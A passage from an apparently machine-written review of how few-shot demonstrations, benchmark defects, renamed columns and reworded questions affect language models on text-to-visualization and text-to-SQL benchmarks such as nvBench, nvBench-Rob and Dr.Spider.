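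The single-table rows are the most trustworthy, since neither the odd scoring of joins nor the mixture of questions affects them. In those rows, exact accuracy differed by 25 points and execution accuracy by 6, so most of the apparent loss on new databases came from how the model wrote the query. The loss on multi-table charts seems to have been real, but that estimate is based on only about 130 question–chart pairs (5% of the roughly 2,600 in a tenth of nvBench), spread over a small number of databases.

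Even after these corrections, one of the two test sets may be harder than the other. A tester could keep the test questions fixed, as Chang and Fosler-Lussier did for SQL, by running the held-out questions twice and adding some examples about the same databases to the pool the second time.

The gap is between demonstrations that may concern the test database and demonstrations about other nvBench databases, so it doesn't measure a same-source advantage either. How much nvBench demonstrations add over demonstrations from elsewhere remains unknown. It could be considerable, because going from one demonstration to 20 raised the execution accuracy of text-davinci-003 on held-out databases from 55% to 70%, and the extra examples must have taught the model something other than the test schema. Some of that was presumably the Visualization Query Language itself, which seldom appears outside research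 papers, and some may have been nvBench's own conventions.

### Examples from one database or from several

Wu and colleagues also tested whether it is better to take the demonstrations from one database or several. They used text-davinci-003 on the held-out split and varied the number of databases in the prompt and the number of examples from each. Execution accuracy was 47% with four examples from a single database and 49% with four examples from four databases.

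They conclude that several cross-domain demonstrations are generally more useful than examples from "the same database domain". This does not contradict the SQL results on KaggleDBQA, where examples about the test database were by far the most helpful, because the "same database" here is a single training database unrelated to the test question. Both kinds of demonstration in this experiment come from the same benchmark as the test questions.

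The effect of spreading the examples is also small, at two points, or about 50 questions if the test set is a tenth of nvBench. A single demonstration gave 45% in this experiment but 55% in the earlier one-demonstration test, which used the same model and the same way of describing the tables. That 10-point difference is five times the effect of spreading the examples. Perhaps the earlier prompts contained the most similar example from the whole pool, while this experiment was tied to particular databases.

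It still makes sense that variety would help. Examples from four databases show more kinds of column and more ways of joining tables than examples from one, and a model is less likely to copy a table name from them by mistake. But the variety among nvBench databases is limited. Wu and colleagues acknowledge the limitation that all their experiments used one synthesised dataset derived from a text-to-SQL dataset, and they hoped to extend the work to real data.

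Three graduate students and three undergraduates, all in computer science, tested the system by looking at charts from five nvBench databases and asking for them in their own words. The prompts again contained 20 demonstrations. The graduate students obtained 95.6% of the hard charts and the undergraduates 84.4% of the easy ones, which would be 43 and 38 out of 45 attempts. These scores are high for wording that does not come from the benchmark. However, the students could reword a failed request up to three times, and they could see the target chart, whereas real users usually don't know what the right chart looks like.

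### What nvBench examples teach

At least for small models, much of the benefit of demonstrations comes from showing the model how to write the chart language. In *Visualization Generation with Large Language Models*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2024) tested six open models of roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters on nvBench's single-table questions. The models had to write Vega-Lite specifications without the simpler query language in between. One prompt listed rules for avoiding common errors, and another gave one nvBench example for each chart type.

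| Prompt | Specifications that rendered | Charts with the right data | Right data, as a share of those that rendered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 12.9% | 6.2% | 48% |
| nvBench examples | 46.4% | 25.8% | 56% |

The examples quadrupled the share of correct charts, mainly by getting the models to produce specifications that rendered at all. Charts that rendered were only somewhat more likely to show the right data with examples than without. Wang and colleagues likewise conclude that the models lacked knowledge of Vega-Lite's grammar more than reasoning ability.

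Pie charts are the clearest case. With only rules in the prompt, none of the six models produced a correct one. They kept specifying x and y axes, which pie charts don't have. With examples in the prompt, 21.6% of the pie charts were correct. Any valid Vega-Lite pie chart, whether from nvBench or the Vega-Lite manual, would presumably have taught the models to leave out the axes. Examples from the same benchmark can therefore produce much better results than no examples, even if little of the gain comes from their sharing a source with the test questions. Models that already know the chart language well should gain less from such examples.

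There are other things, though, that only nvBench's own examples could teach, because some of its reference charts are arbitrary or wrong. Wang and colleagues went through the disagreements between the models and the references, and found that nvBench was sometimes to blame:

- One question asks for "the proportion of the number of ranks for each rank" among a university's staff. The natural answer is 27 professors, 8 associate professors, 15 assistant professors and 8 instructors. The reference chart shows 1, 2, 2 and 2, figures that relate to gender instead of the number of people.
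- Another chart groups notes by day of the week, although the question mentions no unit of time and the data records each note to the second.
- Some questions do not name a chart type, but the reference allows only one. For one pie chart, only two of the five wordings ask for a pie, and the models reasonably drew bars for the other three. Wang and colleagues put the share of such cases at 18.39%.
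- The references often drop the decimals from numbers before adding or averaging them, so a model that calculates correctly gets a different total.

They also excluded all line charts with several groups from their evaluation, because many references merged data from different years although the questions didn't require it.

Demonstrations can help a model reproduce some of these defects but not others. No example will help it guess that a question about ranks is really about gender. But a model that sees several nvBench questions about proportions, all answered with pie charts, may well draw a pie chart for the next one, and several examples that group dates by weekday could lead it to group them that way too. It would then score higher without choosing charts any better. Such a gain would be a same-source advantage in the strict sense, but worthless to a user. Nobody appears to have measured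 how large it is.

The defects also make a low score less informative. If the model draws a sensible bar chart and the reference is a pie chart, both exact and execution accuracy can count the answer as wrong. However, most of the errors that Wu and colleagues analysed were in the data part of the task, which charts have in common with SQL. With 20 demonstrations on held-out databases, 73.8% of text-davinci-003's mistakes concerned the data and 26.2% the visual side, such as the chart type or the axes. Filters and sorting were the largest source of errors.

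### Training on one benchmark and testing on others

A more recent experiment tested transfer from one chart benchmark to others, though with training instead of demonstrations. In *Aligning Text, Code, and Vision*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) trained small open models on 1,749 questions from the Text2Vis benchmark and tested them on three other benchmarks without further adaptation. The models write Python code for the chart and a short answer in words.

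The training method is reinforcement learning. For each question, the model writes eight different answers. Other models check whether the wording is right, whether the code suits the request and whether the chart is readable and correct, and a program checks whether the code runs. The training then makes answers that score above the average of the eight more likely and the rest less likely. Rahman and colleagues call the result RL-Text2Vis. For the version with 7 billion parameters, the scores before and after training were:

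| Test benchmark | Code that runs | Chart correctness, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Text2Vis, held-out questions | 77% → 91% | 2.69 → 3.86 |
| nvBench | 75% → 93% | 2.34 → 3.28 |
| PandasPlotBench | 65% → 75% | 2.49 → 3.37 |
| VisEval | 57% → 72% | 0.69 → 1.37 |

Most of the improvement carried over to the other benchmarks, so the model had learned more than the peculiarities of Text2Vis, its training benchmark. The share of code that runs rose by 14 points on Text2Vis and by 18 on nvBench. Chart correctness, as judged by GPT-4o, rose by 1.17 on Text2Vis and by 0.68 to 0.94 on the others.

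Ordinary fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate the reference answers to the same questions, transferred less well. It raised correctness by 0.63 on Text2Vis, 0.45 on nvBench and 0.18 on VisEval, possibly because imitation also teaches the style of the references, which does not help on another benchmark, while rewarding any chart that works does not require a particular style.

Rahman and colleagues did not train the model on nvBench, so A(t,t) is missing here too. The experiment shows that a model can learn from one chart benchmark and improve on another, but not how much performance is lost by training and testing on different benchmarks.

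The VisEval results also show why a low score on a foreign benchmark is poor evidence of a source effect. VisEval's 2,524 questions on 146 databases were filtered from nvBench, so the two benchmarks should be about equally foreign to a model trained on Text2Vis. Yet the trained model's charts scored 3.28 on nvBench and 1.37 on VisEval. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difficulty of VisEval to its multi-table schemas. Multi-table questions also distinguished the two test sets of Wu and colleagues. Another part of the difference comes from code that fails. An average of 0.69 on a scale that starts at 1 is possible only if failed charts count as zero or close to it.

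Code can run without producing the right chart. On VisEval, the trained model's code ran for 72% of the questions, but its average correctness score of 1.37 means that most of the charts did not show what the user had asked for. On Text2Vis, Rahman and colleagues require a score of at least 3.5 for a pass.

### Newer chart benchmarks

Two newer benchmarks test abilities that nvBench leaves out. The first, *nvBench 2.0* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025), covers questions with more than one good answer. Its creators started from nvBench's tables and charts and made the questions ambiguous on purpose. For instance, a request to compare the ages of a college's male and female staff could mean a bar chart of the average ages or a chart of the full distribution. The benchmark has 7,878 questions and 24,076 acceptable charts, about three per question, so a model no longer loses points for choosing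 a reasonable alternative to a single reference.

The main score, F1@3, combines the share of a system's top three suggestions that are acceptable with the share of all acceptable charts that those suggestions cover. GPT-4o scored 59.0 out of 100, and Step-Text2Vis, which Luo, Huang and colleagues trained on the benchmark, scored 81.5. Much of that lead may come from training on the same kind of ambiguity. The split between training and test questions was random, apparently without separating the databases, so Step-Text2Vis may also have seen the test databases in training. The same overlap inflated the early scores on nvBench. nvBench 2.0 also reuses nvBench's 780 tables, so it offers little evidence about performance on unfamiliar data.

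The second benchmark, *VisCodeBench* (Nguyen, Elton and colleagues, 2026), differs more from nvBench. It contains 2,672 charts that people had made for their own purposes: 843 from course notebooks on the code-sharing site GitHub, 805 from scientific papers and 1,024 from Our World in Data, a website with statistics on global problems. Many are much more complicated than the charts in nvBench, which has four basic chart types and always draws a single plot. The charts from papers cover 21 types and contain 2.5 plots on average, and the code for each sets about 20 drawing options, compared with 10 for nvBench. The data can also be in any format, and for 349 of the charts from papers, a system has to transform or simulate data before plotting.

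Nguyen and colleagues tested coding agents, which can run their code, look at the result and try again. The agents received the data, the request and sometimes the surrounding code, but no demonstrations. In the table, data similarity measures how closely the plotted points match those in the original chart, with 1 as a perfect match. A language model judged correctness by comparing images of the generated and original charts.

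| Source of the charts | Codex with GPT-5: similarity | Correctness, out of 100 | Claude Code with Opus 4.7: similarity | Correctness, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Course notebooks | 0.61 | 69.9 | 0.68 | 74.7 |
| Scientific papers | 0.80 | 72.4 | 0.81 | 77.0 |
| Our World in Data | 0.68 | 73.7 | 0.69 | 78.8 |

Both agents completed 100% of the tasks, to the nearest per cent, and chose the right chart type at least 90% of the time. Plotting the right data remains difficult. That fits the earlier finding that data errors outnumber visual ones, although the 2023 models were far weaker and worked on much simpler charts. The open model Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, slightly outperformed both commercial models on the course notebooks, with scores of 0.70 and 75.4, but fell behind on the other two sources.

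The software around the model also affects results. With GPT-5, an older chart-making pipeline called LIDA completed 79% of the Our World in Data tasks, while Codex completed all of them. Researchers comparing benchmarks therefore need to keep the whole system fixed, not just the model, before they attribute a difference to the source of the examples.

VisCodeBench is more realistic than nvBench in its charts and data, but less so in its wording. The researchers who sent in charts from their papers also wrote requests, but many of these were too abstract or looked machine-written. Nguyen and colleagues had GPT-5 draft new ones, which experienced programmers then revised. Requests for Our World in Data, which had none, were produced the same way. Only the course notebooks use requests written for real assignments. Codex with GPT-5 did significantly better on the notebooks and papers when the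 requests were entirely machine-generated. Nguyen and colleagues think this is because those requests specify more of the details.

VisCodeBench has no example pool, and its makers keep the full dataset private to prevent training on it. Its scores therefore don't benefit from same-benchmark demonstrations, but they also can't show what such demonstrations would add. Borrowing demonstrations from nvBench would be difficult because its answers are chart queries, while these agents write Python. A model shown chart queries and asked for Python might fail because of the notation alone. Text2Vis and PandasPlotBench would make a better pair for a few-shot test, as both expect Python code and neither is a reworked version of the other.

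## Renamed columns and reworded questions in chart generation

Another way to test how much a chart generator depends on nvBench is to keep nvBench's examples in the prompt and change the test. In *Towards Robustness of Text-to-Visualization Translation against Lexical and Phrasal Variability*, Lu, Song and colleagues (2025) reworded nvBench's questions and renamed its columns. Accuracy fell for every system, including from 71% to 14% for one few-shot system. However, much of the loss on renamed columns seems to come from a conflict between the old examples and the new names, which would not arise with an entirely new database.

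### How Lu and colleagues altered nvBench

nvBench questions often repeat column names, and even keywords of the chart language such as "bin" and "group", so a model can answer many of them by matching words. Lu and colleagues built a test set, nvBench-Rob, in which this shortcut mostly fails. They divided nvBench at random into 80% for training, 4.5% for development and 15.5% for testing. They then altered the development part, which has 1,182 question–chart pairs over 104 databases with 3,050 columns. Three quarters of the charts are plain bar charts.

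ChatGPT made the first draft. It replaced most nouns in the questions with synonyms and avoided the column names, so that "a bar chart about the change of salary over hire_date" became "a histogram showing the change in wage over the date of hire". To rename each column, it was given the database, table, data type and old name, and it proposed a new name with a similar meaning. It could not interpret some abbreviations, such as `HH_ID` in a table called `happy_hour`, and Lu and colleagues corrected the whole dataset by hand. This produced three versions of the same 1,182 items, one with reworded questions, one with renamed columns and one with both.

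The training set and the example pool stayed as they were. Every demonstration therefore had nvBench's original wording and original column names.

### Accuracy on the three versions

The table shows exact accuracy in per cent. Seq2Vis and the Transformer are the early trained models from the previous section. RGVisNet is also a trained model, which retrieves a similar chart query from nvBench and revises it. Llama-3.2-1B is a very small language model that Lu and colleagues fine-tuned on nvBench. The last three systems prompt a language model with nvBench examples. GRED, one of the three, uses GPT-3.5.

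| System | Original | Reworded questions | Renamed columns | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Vis | 79.73 | 34.52 | 14.55 | 5.50 |
| Transformer | 68.69 | 36.04 | 29.61 | 12.77 |
| RGVisNet | 85.17 | 45.87 | 44.91 | 24.81 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuned | about 91 | 71.91 | 49.41 | 41.37 |
| Plain few-shot prompting | – | 22.17 | 17.26 | 17.18 |
| Prompt4Vis | 70.73 | 17.49 | 14.84 | 13.70 |
| GRED | 68.70 | 59.98 | 61.93 | 54.85 |

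The original scores for Llama and GRED can be calculated from the drops that Lu and colleagues report. The original scores may come from nvBench's test set rather than the development set that Lu and colleagues altered, but with a random split the two should be about equally hard.

RGVisNet's original accuracy was 85.17%. It fell by about 40 points when either the questions were reworded or the columns were renamed, and by about 60 points when both changes were made. This is roughly the drop that two unrelated problems would produce. RGVisNet kept 54% of its original accuracy after the rewording and 53% after the renaming, so unrelated problems would leave it with an accuracy of about 24% (0.54 × 0.53 × 85.17).

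Prompt4Vis, by contrast, lost more than 50 points from either renaming columns or rewording questions, but hardly any more when both changes were made. If the two changes had caused failures independently, it would have scored below 4% with both. It scored 13.70%, so they must largely have made it fail on the same questions. Perhaps Prompt4Vis relied on questions and column names sharing words, since either change is enough to remove that overlap.

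But that can't be a general weakness of few-shot prompting. GRED's first step, which only shows GPT-3.5 ten similar nvBench examples, scored 62.77% on the same reworded questions. Prompt4Vis itself, or how Lu and colleagues ran it, must account for the other 45 points.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *PROMPT4VIS*, describe how the system chooses its examples. It ranks every training question q by

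φ(q) = αC(q) + (1 − α)I(q),

where C is the similarity to the new question, I is a prediction of how much the example would help, and α sets the balance. It then picks a varied set from the ranking. To train the predictor, Li, Chen and colleagues gave the language model one example at a time and measured how close its answer came to the reference. A separate prompt removes tables that the question doesn't need.

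The predictor learned from nvBench's wording, so it may choose badly for reworded questions. Wrong chart types explain only a small part of the loss, because Prompt4Vis still chose the right type for 87% of the reworded questions. It got the axes right for only 36%, compared with 88% for GRED. Until the cause is clearer, the fall from 70.73% to 13.70% is weak evidence about few-shot prompting in general.

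### Old column names in the answers

GRED, which Lu and colleagues designed for this problem, gives more insight because they tested its steps separately. It calls the language model three times:

1. It retrieves the ten nvBench questions most similar to the new one and shows them with their schemas and chart queries. The model then drafts a query for the new question and schema.
2. It retrieves the ten nvBench queries most similar to the draft, and the model rewrites the draft in their style.
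3. It supplies a description of every table and column in the test database, which the model wrote beforehand. The model replaces any column name in the query that does not exist. Lu and colleagues leave the question out of this prompt, because its wording might make a wrong name look right.

They illustrate the process with a database of employees. A user wants the average manager id for each job, counting only employees who earn between 8,000 and 12,000 and meet a condition on commission or department. In the test database, `salary` is now called `wage`, and `department_id` is now `Dept_ID`. The example pool contains almost the same request with the old names. Here is how the three conditions in the query's filter develop:

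| Stage | Pay | Commission | Department |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | `salary BETWEEN 8000 AND 12000` | `commission_pct != "null"` | `department_id != 40` |
| Draft | `salary BETWEEN 8000 AND 12000` | `commission_pct IS NOT NULL` | `department_id <> 40` |
| After the style step | `salary BETWEEN 8000 AND 12000` | `commission_pct != "null"` | `department_id != 40` |
| After the repair step | `wage BETWEEN 8000 AND 12000` | `COMMISSION_PCT != "null"` | `Dept_ID != 40` |

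The first prompt included the new schema, yet the draft has the old column names. The model could have taken `salary` from the question, which uses that word, but not `department_id`, because the question has "department number" instead. The demonstration is the most likely source of `department_id`, although nvBench has been public since 2021 and the model may also have seen the name in training.

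Another question about the same employees shows that few-shot models don't always copy. The request is for department ids by first name "in a histogram", and the columns have been renamed `Dept_ID` and `Fname`. RGVisNet and the Transformer wrote the old names, `DEPARTMENT_ID` and `FIRST_NAME`, which they had learned in training. Prompt4Vis wrote the new names but failed because it put them on the wrong axes and gave the chart type as `HISTOGRAM`, which the chart language does not have. GRED's prompt lists the four permitted types, which probably prevents this kind of error.

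### What each step of GRED adds

| Version of GRED | Reworded questions | Renamed columns | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three steps | 59.98 | 61.93 | 54.85 |
| Without the style step | 61.08 | 62.10 | 51.90 |
| Without the repair step | 61.68 | 42.47 | 38.57 |
| First step only | 62.77 | 42.13 | 36.46 |

Without the repair step, accuracy on renamed columns fell from 61.93% to 42.47%. So about one question in five failed because the model used names that did not exist in the database, which it could correct once it had to check them. On reworded questions, where the columns kept their names, the repair step lowered accuracy by nearly 2 points.

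Lu and colleagues conclude that prompted systems cope better with such changes than trained ones. Their table doesn't support this as a general claim, since the two systems besides GRED that rely on prompts alone scored lowest or nearly lowest on reworded questions. GRED did well on renamed columns because it has a step designed to handle them. Without that step, it scored below both RGVisNet and the fine-tuned Llama on the renamed columns.

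The style step adds little, although Lu and colleagues call it very important. It raised accuracy by 3 points on the version where they changed both questions and columns, and lowered it slightly on the other two. With 1,182 questions, a score near 60% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the smaller differences could easily be chance.

The ten demonstrations in the first step already show nvBench's style, so the second step has little left to correct, and the style could affect the score more than the second step's effect suggests. In the employee example, the draft tested for a missing commission with `IS NOT NULL`, the standard SQL form. The second step changed this to a comparison with the text "null", because nvBench's queries do that. The change counts toward exact accuracy whether or not it improves the chart. Measuring how much nvBench's style contributes would require replacing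 the demonstrations in the first step with examples from another benchmark, and none of the systems in the comparison had such examples.

### Outdated examples and new databases

Because the split was random, most of the 104 test databases also appear in the training set, so a demonstration can describe the test database under its old names. The same thing could happen at a company that renamed its columns without updating its stored examples. This is a narrower problem than working with an unfamiliar database, for which no outdated examples exist.

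Li, Chen and colleagues tested Prompt4Vis on nvBench databases that they had kept out of the example pool, and its exact accuracy averaged 52.69% over five such splits. That is more than three times the 14.84% it reached on mostly familiar databases with renamed columns. The comparison is imperfect, because questions about the held-out databases still named the columns correctly, while questions about the renamed databases used the old column names. Even so, the 14.84% can't be read as an estimate of performance on new databases.

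The decomposition from the first section makes the missing measurement clear. Let n be original nvBench and r the version with renamed columns. Then

A(n,n) − A(n,r) = [A(r,r) − A(n,r)] + [A(n,n) − A(r,r)].

The first bracket is the drop caused by outdated demonstrations. The second is how much harder the new names are when the demonstrations use them too. Lu and colleagues did not measure A(r,r), although they could have made the demonstrations for it by applying their list of new names to the example pool.

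In GRED, repairing the names afterwards raised accuracy to 61.93%, and demonstrations with the right names should work at least about as well. If so, a rough estimate is that outdated demonstrations lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy by about 19 points and the new names themselves lowered it by at most 7. The 19-point figure may be too high, because the repair step also corrects names that the model took from the question or invented.

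Renaming columns is also a milder change than rearranging the same data into different tables, which *Same Data, Different Schemas* (2026) tests for SQL.

On reworded questions, the random split probably has the opposite effect and makes GRED look more robust than it is. Retrieval by meaning can match questions despite synonyms, so GRED may still retrieve an example of the same chart that a reworded question asks for. In a prompt from Lu and colleagues' (2024) preprint, the last demonstration and the test question both ask for a bar chart of the id and weight of all pets older than 1, and differ only in how to sort the bars.

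Such close matches may be common. If Lu and colleagues split nvBench pair by pair, and a test question's chart has two other wordings, there is a 96% chance that at least one of them is in the training set (1 − 0.2²). They may instead have kept all wordings of a chart together, since Wu and colleagues say the usual random split is over visualization queries. Even then, the pool would contain closely related charts from the same databases, as the pets example shows.

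The gains from retrieval fit this explanation. On held-out databases, Li, Chen and colleagues raised accuracy by 17 points, from 33.51% to 50.15%, by replacing random examples with similar ones. On nvBench-Rob's reworded questions, GRED's first step scored 41 points more than plain few-shot prompting with the same number of examples. Only part of the extra gain may come from near copies, because Lu and colleagues do not explain how they chose the examples for plain prompting, and the prompts may have differed in other ways. The fine-tuned Llama's result also fits. With only a billion parameters, it had the highest score on reworded questions, 71.91%, which is easier to explain if it had learned many of the charts, or very similar ones, in training.

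### Exact matching and missing information

A query that asks for `department_id` when the column is now called `Dept_ID` produces no chart, so execution accuracy would also count it as wrong. Strict scoring therefore doesn't explain the errors with old column names. Scoring matters more for the reworded questions, because exact accuracy alone doesn't show how many of the rejected answers would have given the user an acceptable chart.

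One comparison suggests that the number could be large. Lu and colleagues also tested a system that drafts queries with GRED's first step, runs them and has the model revise them based on the result. It scored 41.29% on reworded questions, 21 points below the first step alone. Some revisions must have broken correct queries, but others may have produced the same chart in a form that the scorer rejected.

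Rewording can also remove information. In nvBench, the phrase "group by job id" names an operation in the reference query, and a paraphrase without it may fit several charts. The word "histogram" is also ambiguous. To a statistician, it means a chart of how often values fall into certain ranges, but in nvBench-Rob's references it means a bar chart. A model that has seen nvBench examples is more likely to guess the bar-chart meaning, but this part of its advantage would not help a user who wanted a statistical histogram.

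*VisInteract* (2026) tests imperfect requests with a benchmark of 1,098 chart requests on 11 databases from BIRD. A language model deliberately made each request ambiguous, incomplete or factually wrong, for example by mentioning a column that doesn't exist. Each item has a list of features the user wants, some of them optional, rather than a single reference chart. Language models check the code and the finished chart against this list, so a different but suitable design can pass. The system may also ask a simulated user questions. The best method that could ask questions completed more than five times as many tasks as methods that could not, which suggests that much of the difficulty with imperfect requests comes from missing information. The benchmark provides no demonstrations, so it doesn't show whether old examples would mislead a model.

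### Evidence from newer models

There appear to be no later scores on nvBench-Rob, and the original comparison covers only systems from 2024 or earlier. *DeepVIS* (2025) compares RGVisNet with newer models such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on chart queries, but apparently without the altered questions and columns. *Towards Reliable Agentic Progressive Text-to-Visualization with Verification Rules* (2026) still includes Prompt4Vis and uses the same exact-match measures, but on a new benchmark where users refine their requests over several turns.

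Two papers study copying itself in simpler tasks. *Z-ICL* (2022) described a "copying effect" in text classification, where models tend to repeat the label of the example closest to the test input, whatever that label is. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a test that separates copying from following the prompt. Each prompt defines endings for made-up words, such as "-or" for big, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many. It then gives "zud-or-um" as the form for one big "zud" and asks for the form for many big "wugs". The correct answer is "wug-or-nak", but a model that copies the closest example writes "wug-or-um". A renamed column presents a similar problem, because the example is right except for one part, and the correct replacement is elsewhere in the prompt.

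Of the 17 models that Yang and colleagues tested, six strongly favoured the copied answer, eight strongly favoured the correct one and three fell in between. Size alone did not determine which answer a model favoured, since Pythia-12B copied while the much smaller and newer Qwen3-1.7B followed the definitions. When the team suppressed copying in one small model during further training, the model still did not produce the correct forms. All 17 were open models of modest size, so the results don't show how often today's leading models copy, but they make it likely that models differ in how often they make GPT-3.5's errors with old names.

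A test on graph databases, which store data as linked points instead of tables, provides a contrast without demonstrations. In *Text2GraphQuery-Bench* (2026), replacing schema names with close synonyms lowered the execution accuracy of Qwen3.7-Max by only 1.26% on average. The model is much newer than GPT-3.5 and the synonyms were deliberately close, so the absence of misleading examples is only one possible reason for the small loss. A direct test would run one model on the old and the new names, with and without demonstrations, and compare the two losses:

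[A(n,n) − A(n,r)] − [A(0,n) − A(0,r)].

If renaming costs more with the old demonstrations in the prompt than without any, the difference is the harm they do.

Current systems have another protection, because a missing column causes an error message. The self-correcting system in Lu and colleagues' comparison could use such messages, but with a model from early 2024 it gained only about 3 points on renamed columns over GRED's first step. Strong coding agents are much better at getting code to run, which Nguyen and colleagues regard as a largely solved problem for charts, and these agents would probably notice and correct most outdated column names. But an nvBench convention such as grouping dates by weekday causes no error, so an agent that copies it from a demonstration gets no signal that the user wanted something else.

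## Reworded questions in text-to-SQL

Rewording the questions typically lowers text-to-SQL systems' scores by about 10 points on Spider and by much less on BIRD. The few-shot examples seem to explain little of this drop, because scores fall about as much when the prompt contains none. The actual cause is harder to identify, since some rewordings change what a question asks for and others make it easier.

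Researchers first reworded Spider in 2021. Gan and colleagues made Spider-Syn by replacing words that refer to a table or column with synonyms, and Deng and colleagues made Spider-Realistic by removing direct mentions of column names. Gan and colleagues also made Spider-DK, whose questions require some knowledge of the subject. Chang, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Dr.Spider* that rules and a few experts can't cover the many ways people phrase a question. A synonym rule changes a teacher's "hometown" to "birthplace", but a user may well ask for teachers "who were born in" a town.

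### Rewording by crowd workers and a language model

For Dr.Spider, crowd workers reworded 100 Spider questions five times each. They saw a short description of the database instead of its schema, so they had less reason to repeat column names than the students who wrote Spider's questions. The workers were told to keep the meaning, but only 270 of the 500 rewordings did. The team sorted these 270 into nine kinds, then showed OPT, an open language model, five examples of each kind and had it reword the questions in Spider's development set. Automatic filters removed many of the results, and people who knew SQL accepted 63% of the rest. This produced nine test sets with about 7,600 reworded questions, each paired with its original.

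The table shows execution accuracy before and after rewording for five of the nine sets. PICARD is a system based on the T5 language model.

| Kind of rewording | Example | Codex | PICARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym for a column | "hometown is not" → "were not born in" | 68.4 → 54.7 | 71.0 → 57.2 |
| Column implied by the question form | "the name of teachers" → "which teachers" | 80.8 → 51.1 | 86.9 → 64.9 |
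| Column implied by an attribute | "the greatest number of year" → "the longest" | 68.9 → 46.2 | 58.8 → 56.3 |
| Value in another form | "USA" → "US" | 72.1 → 59.9 | 72.5 → 53.0 |
| General rephrasing | Same content in a different order | 76.6 → 69.7 | 79.6 → 78.3 |
| Average of all nine sets | | 75.3 → 60.8 | 76.0 → 65.0 |

Neither system received demonstrations. Codex's prompt contained the schema and three sample rows per table. PICARD was trained on Spider's whole training set, which gave it far more exposure to Spider's wording than any prompt can. Yet PICARD lost fewer points on average than Codex (11.0 versus 14.5), and general rephrasing hardly affected it. Familiarity with Spider therefore doesn't seem to make a system more sensitive to rewording.

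Codex's largest drop, almost 30 points, came when the question no longer named the column to return. Chang and colleagues suggest this is because Codex learned from comments in code, which seldom use phrases such as "which teachers". Strict scoring may also explain part of the drop. "Which teachers are aged either 32 or 33" doesn't say whether to return names, ids or both, and only names match the reference. Demonstrations from Spider could help because they show that a question about people usually calls for their names.

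### With and without Spider demonstrations

In the ODIS study, Chang and Fosler-Lussier tested Codex on the same nine sets, with and without demonstrations. They chose the Spider demonstrations using predicted SQL, and the machine-made demonstrations were about the test database.

| Demonstrations in the prompt | Ordinary Spider | Reworded questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7 | 65.3 | 10.4 |
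| From Spider's training set | 82.1 | 70.9 | 11.2 |
| Machine-made | 81.5 | 70.9 | 10.6 |
| Both (ODIS) | 85.2 | 73.4 | 11.8 |

Spider demonstrations raised Codex's accuracy by 6.4 points on ordinary questions and 5.6 on reworded ones, so most of the benefit of same-benchmark examples remained. If Codex had benefited mainly from demonstrations worded like the test questions, the gain should have shrunk much more. Without demonstrations, accuracy was 10.4 points lower on reworded questions than on ordinary ones. With demonstrations, it was 11.2 points lower, so they account for less than a point of the difference.

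The two test sets differ, however. The ordinary score covers Spider's development set once, while the reworded score appears to be an average that weights the nine sets equally, so a set of 119 questions counts as much as one of 2,819. Chang and Fosler-Lussier did not report scores with demonstrations on the original versions of the reworded questions. The mismatch is probably small for Codex without demonstrations, which scored 74.0 on the whole development set and 75.3 on the originals of the nine sets in the Dr.Spider study. The benefit of demonstrations also shrank more as a share of Codex's errors than it did in points. Demonstrations removed 26% of its errors on ordinary questions (6.4 of 24.3 points) and 16% on reworded ones (5.6 of 34.7).

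The way ODIS chooses examples probably helped. It bases the choice on the SQL of Codex's first attempt, so rewording a question changes the examples only if it changes that SQL. Prompt4Vis, the chart system that lost more than 50 points on reworded questions, chooses examples by comparing the questions themselves.

The reworded questions keep Spider's databases and reference queries, so demonstrations from Spider's training set still show the right SQL conventions. Testing whether these demonstrations work better than ones from elsewhere would require running Dr.Spider with examples from BIRD.

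### Questions written from the reference query

In *Evaluating NL2SQL via SQL2NL*, Safarzadeh, Oroojlooyjadid and Roth (2025) give a language model the schema and the reference query and ask for ten different questions that the query would answer. Because the model sees the column names, its questions tend to use them, which should make schema linking easier than with the original question. The same model then turns each question back into SQL. The paper mentions no few-shot examples for either step.

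On 1,000 questions from Spider's development set, execution accuracy fell for all four models:

| Model | Drop in points | Original questions | Reworded questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 20.4 | 62.9% | 42.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 12.2 | 77.4% | 65.2% |
| LLaMA3.1-405B | 10.3 | 79.5% | 69.2% |
| LLaMA3.3-70B | 10.2 | 77.1% | 66.9% |

Safarzadeh and colleagues conclude that small models handle new wording less well. But each model answered questions it had reworded itself, and a small model presumably does this worse. LLaMA3.1-8B's 20-point drop therefore combines poor rewording with poor translation into SQL. Giving all four models the same reworded questions would have separated the two effects.

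Some published rewordings ask for something different from the original question. One Spider question asks for the maker of the car produced in the earliest year, and the year. All five rewordings shown ask only for the maker, so a model that answers them correctly returns one column too few. Another question asks for the id, name and number of countries of each continent, and is reworded as "What is the distribution of countries across different continents?" A user may well say this, but it doesn't indicate that the answer should include the id. Safarzadeh and colleagues consider more than 98% of the rewordings reliable because a language model scored their similarity to the original above 0.6, but a rewording can omit a requested column and still be very similar to the original.

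The losses are also concentrated in queries that sort their results. These made up 22% of the questions but about 60% of LLaMA3.3-70B's total loss. The model's score fell from 74.8% to 46.8% on them, and by only 5.2 points on all other questions. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of sorting, but a rewording can easily leave out the intended row order, and the scorer may then reject a reasonable answer.

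A further experiment with GPT-4o mini suggests that the problem lies in particular wordings. The model answered 76.0% of the original questions correctly on the first attempt, and 81.3% at least once in ten attempts. When given ten rewordings of each question instead, it answered 67.1% of the rewordings correctly, but 84.6% of the questions correctly in at least one rewording. So for at least 17.5% of the questions, it answered some rewordings correctly and others incorrectly.

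BIRD gave a different picture. Safarzadeh and colleagues report its results for LLaMA3.3-70B by the number of joins between tables:

| Joins in the reference query | Questions | Original | Reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 247 | 59.5% | 59.7% |
| 1 | 571 | 56.6% | 52.1% |
| 2 | 122 | 43.4% | 45.2% |
| 3 | 14 | 35.7% | 54.3% |

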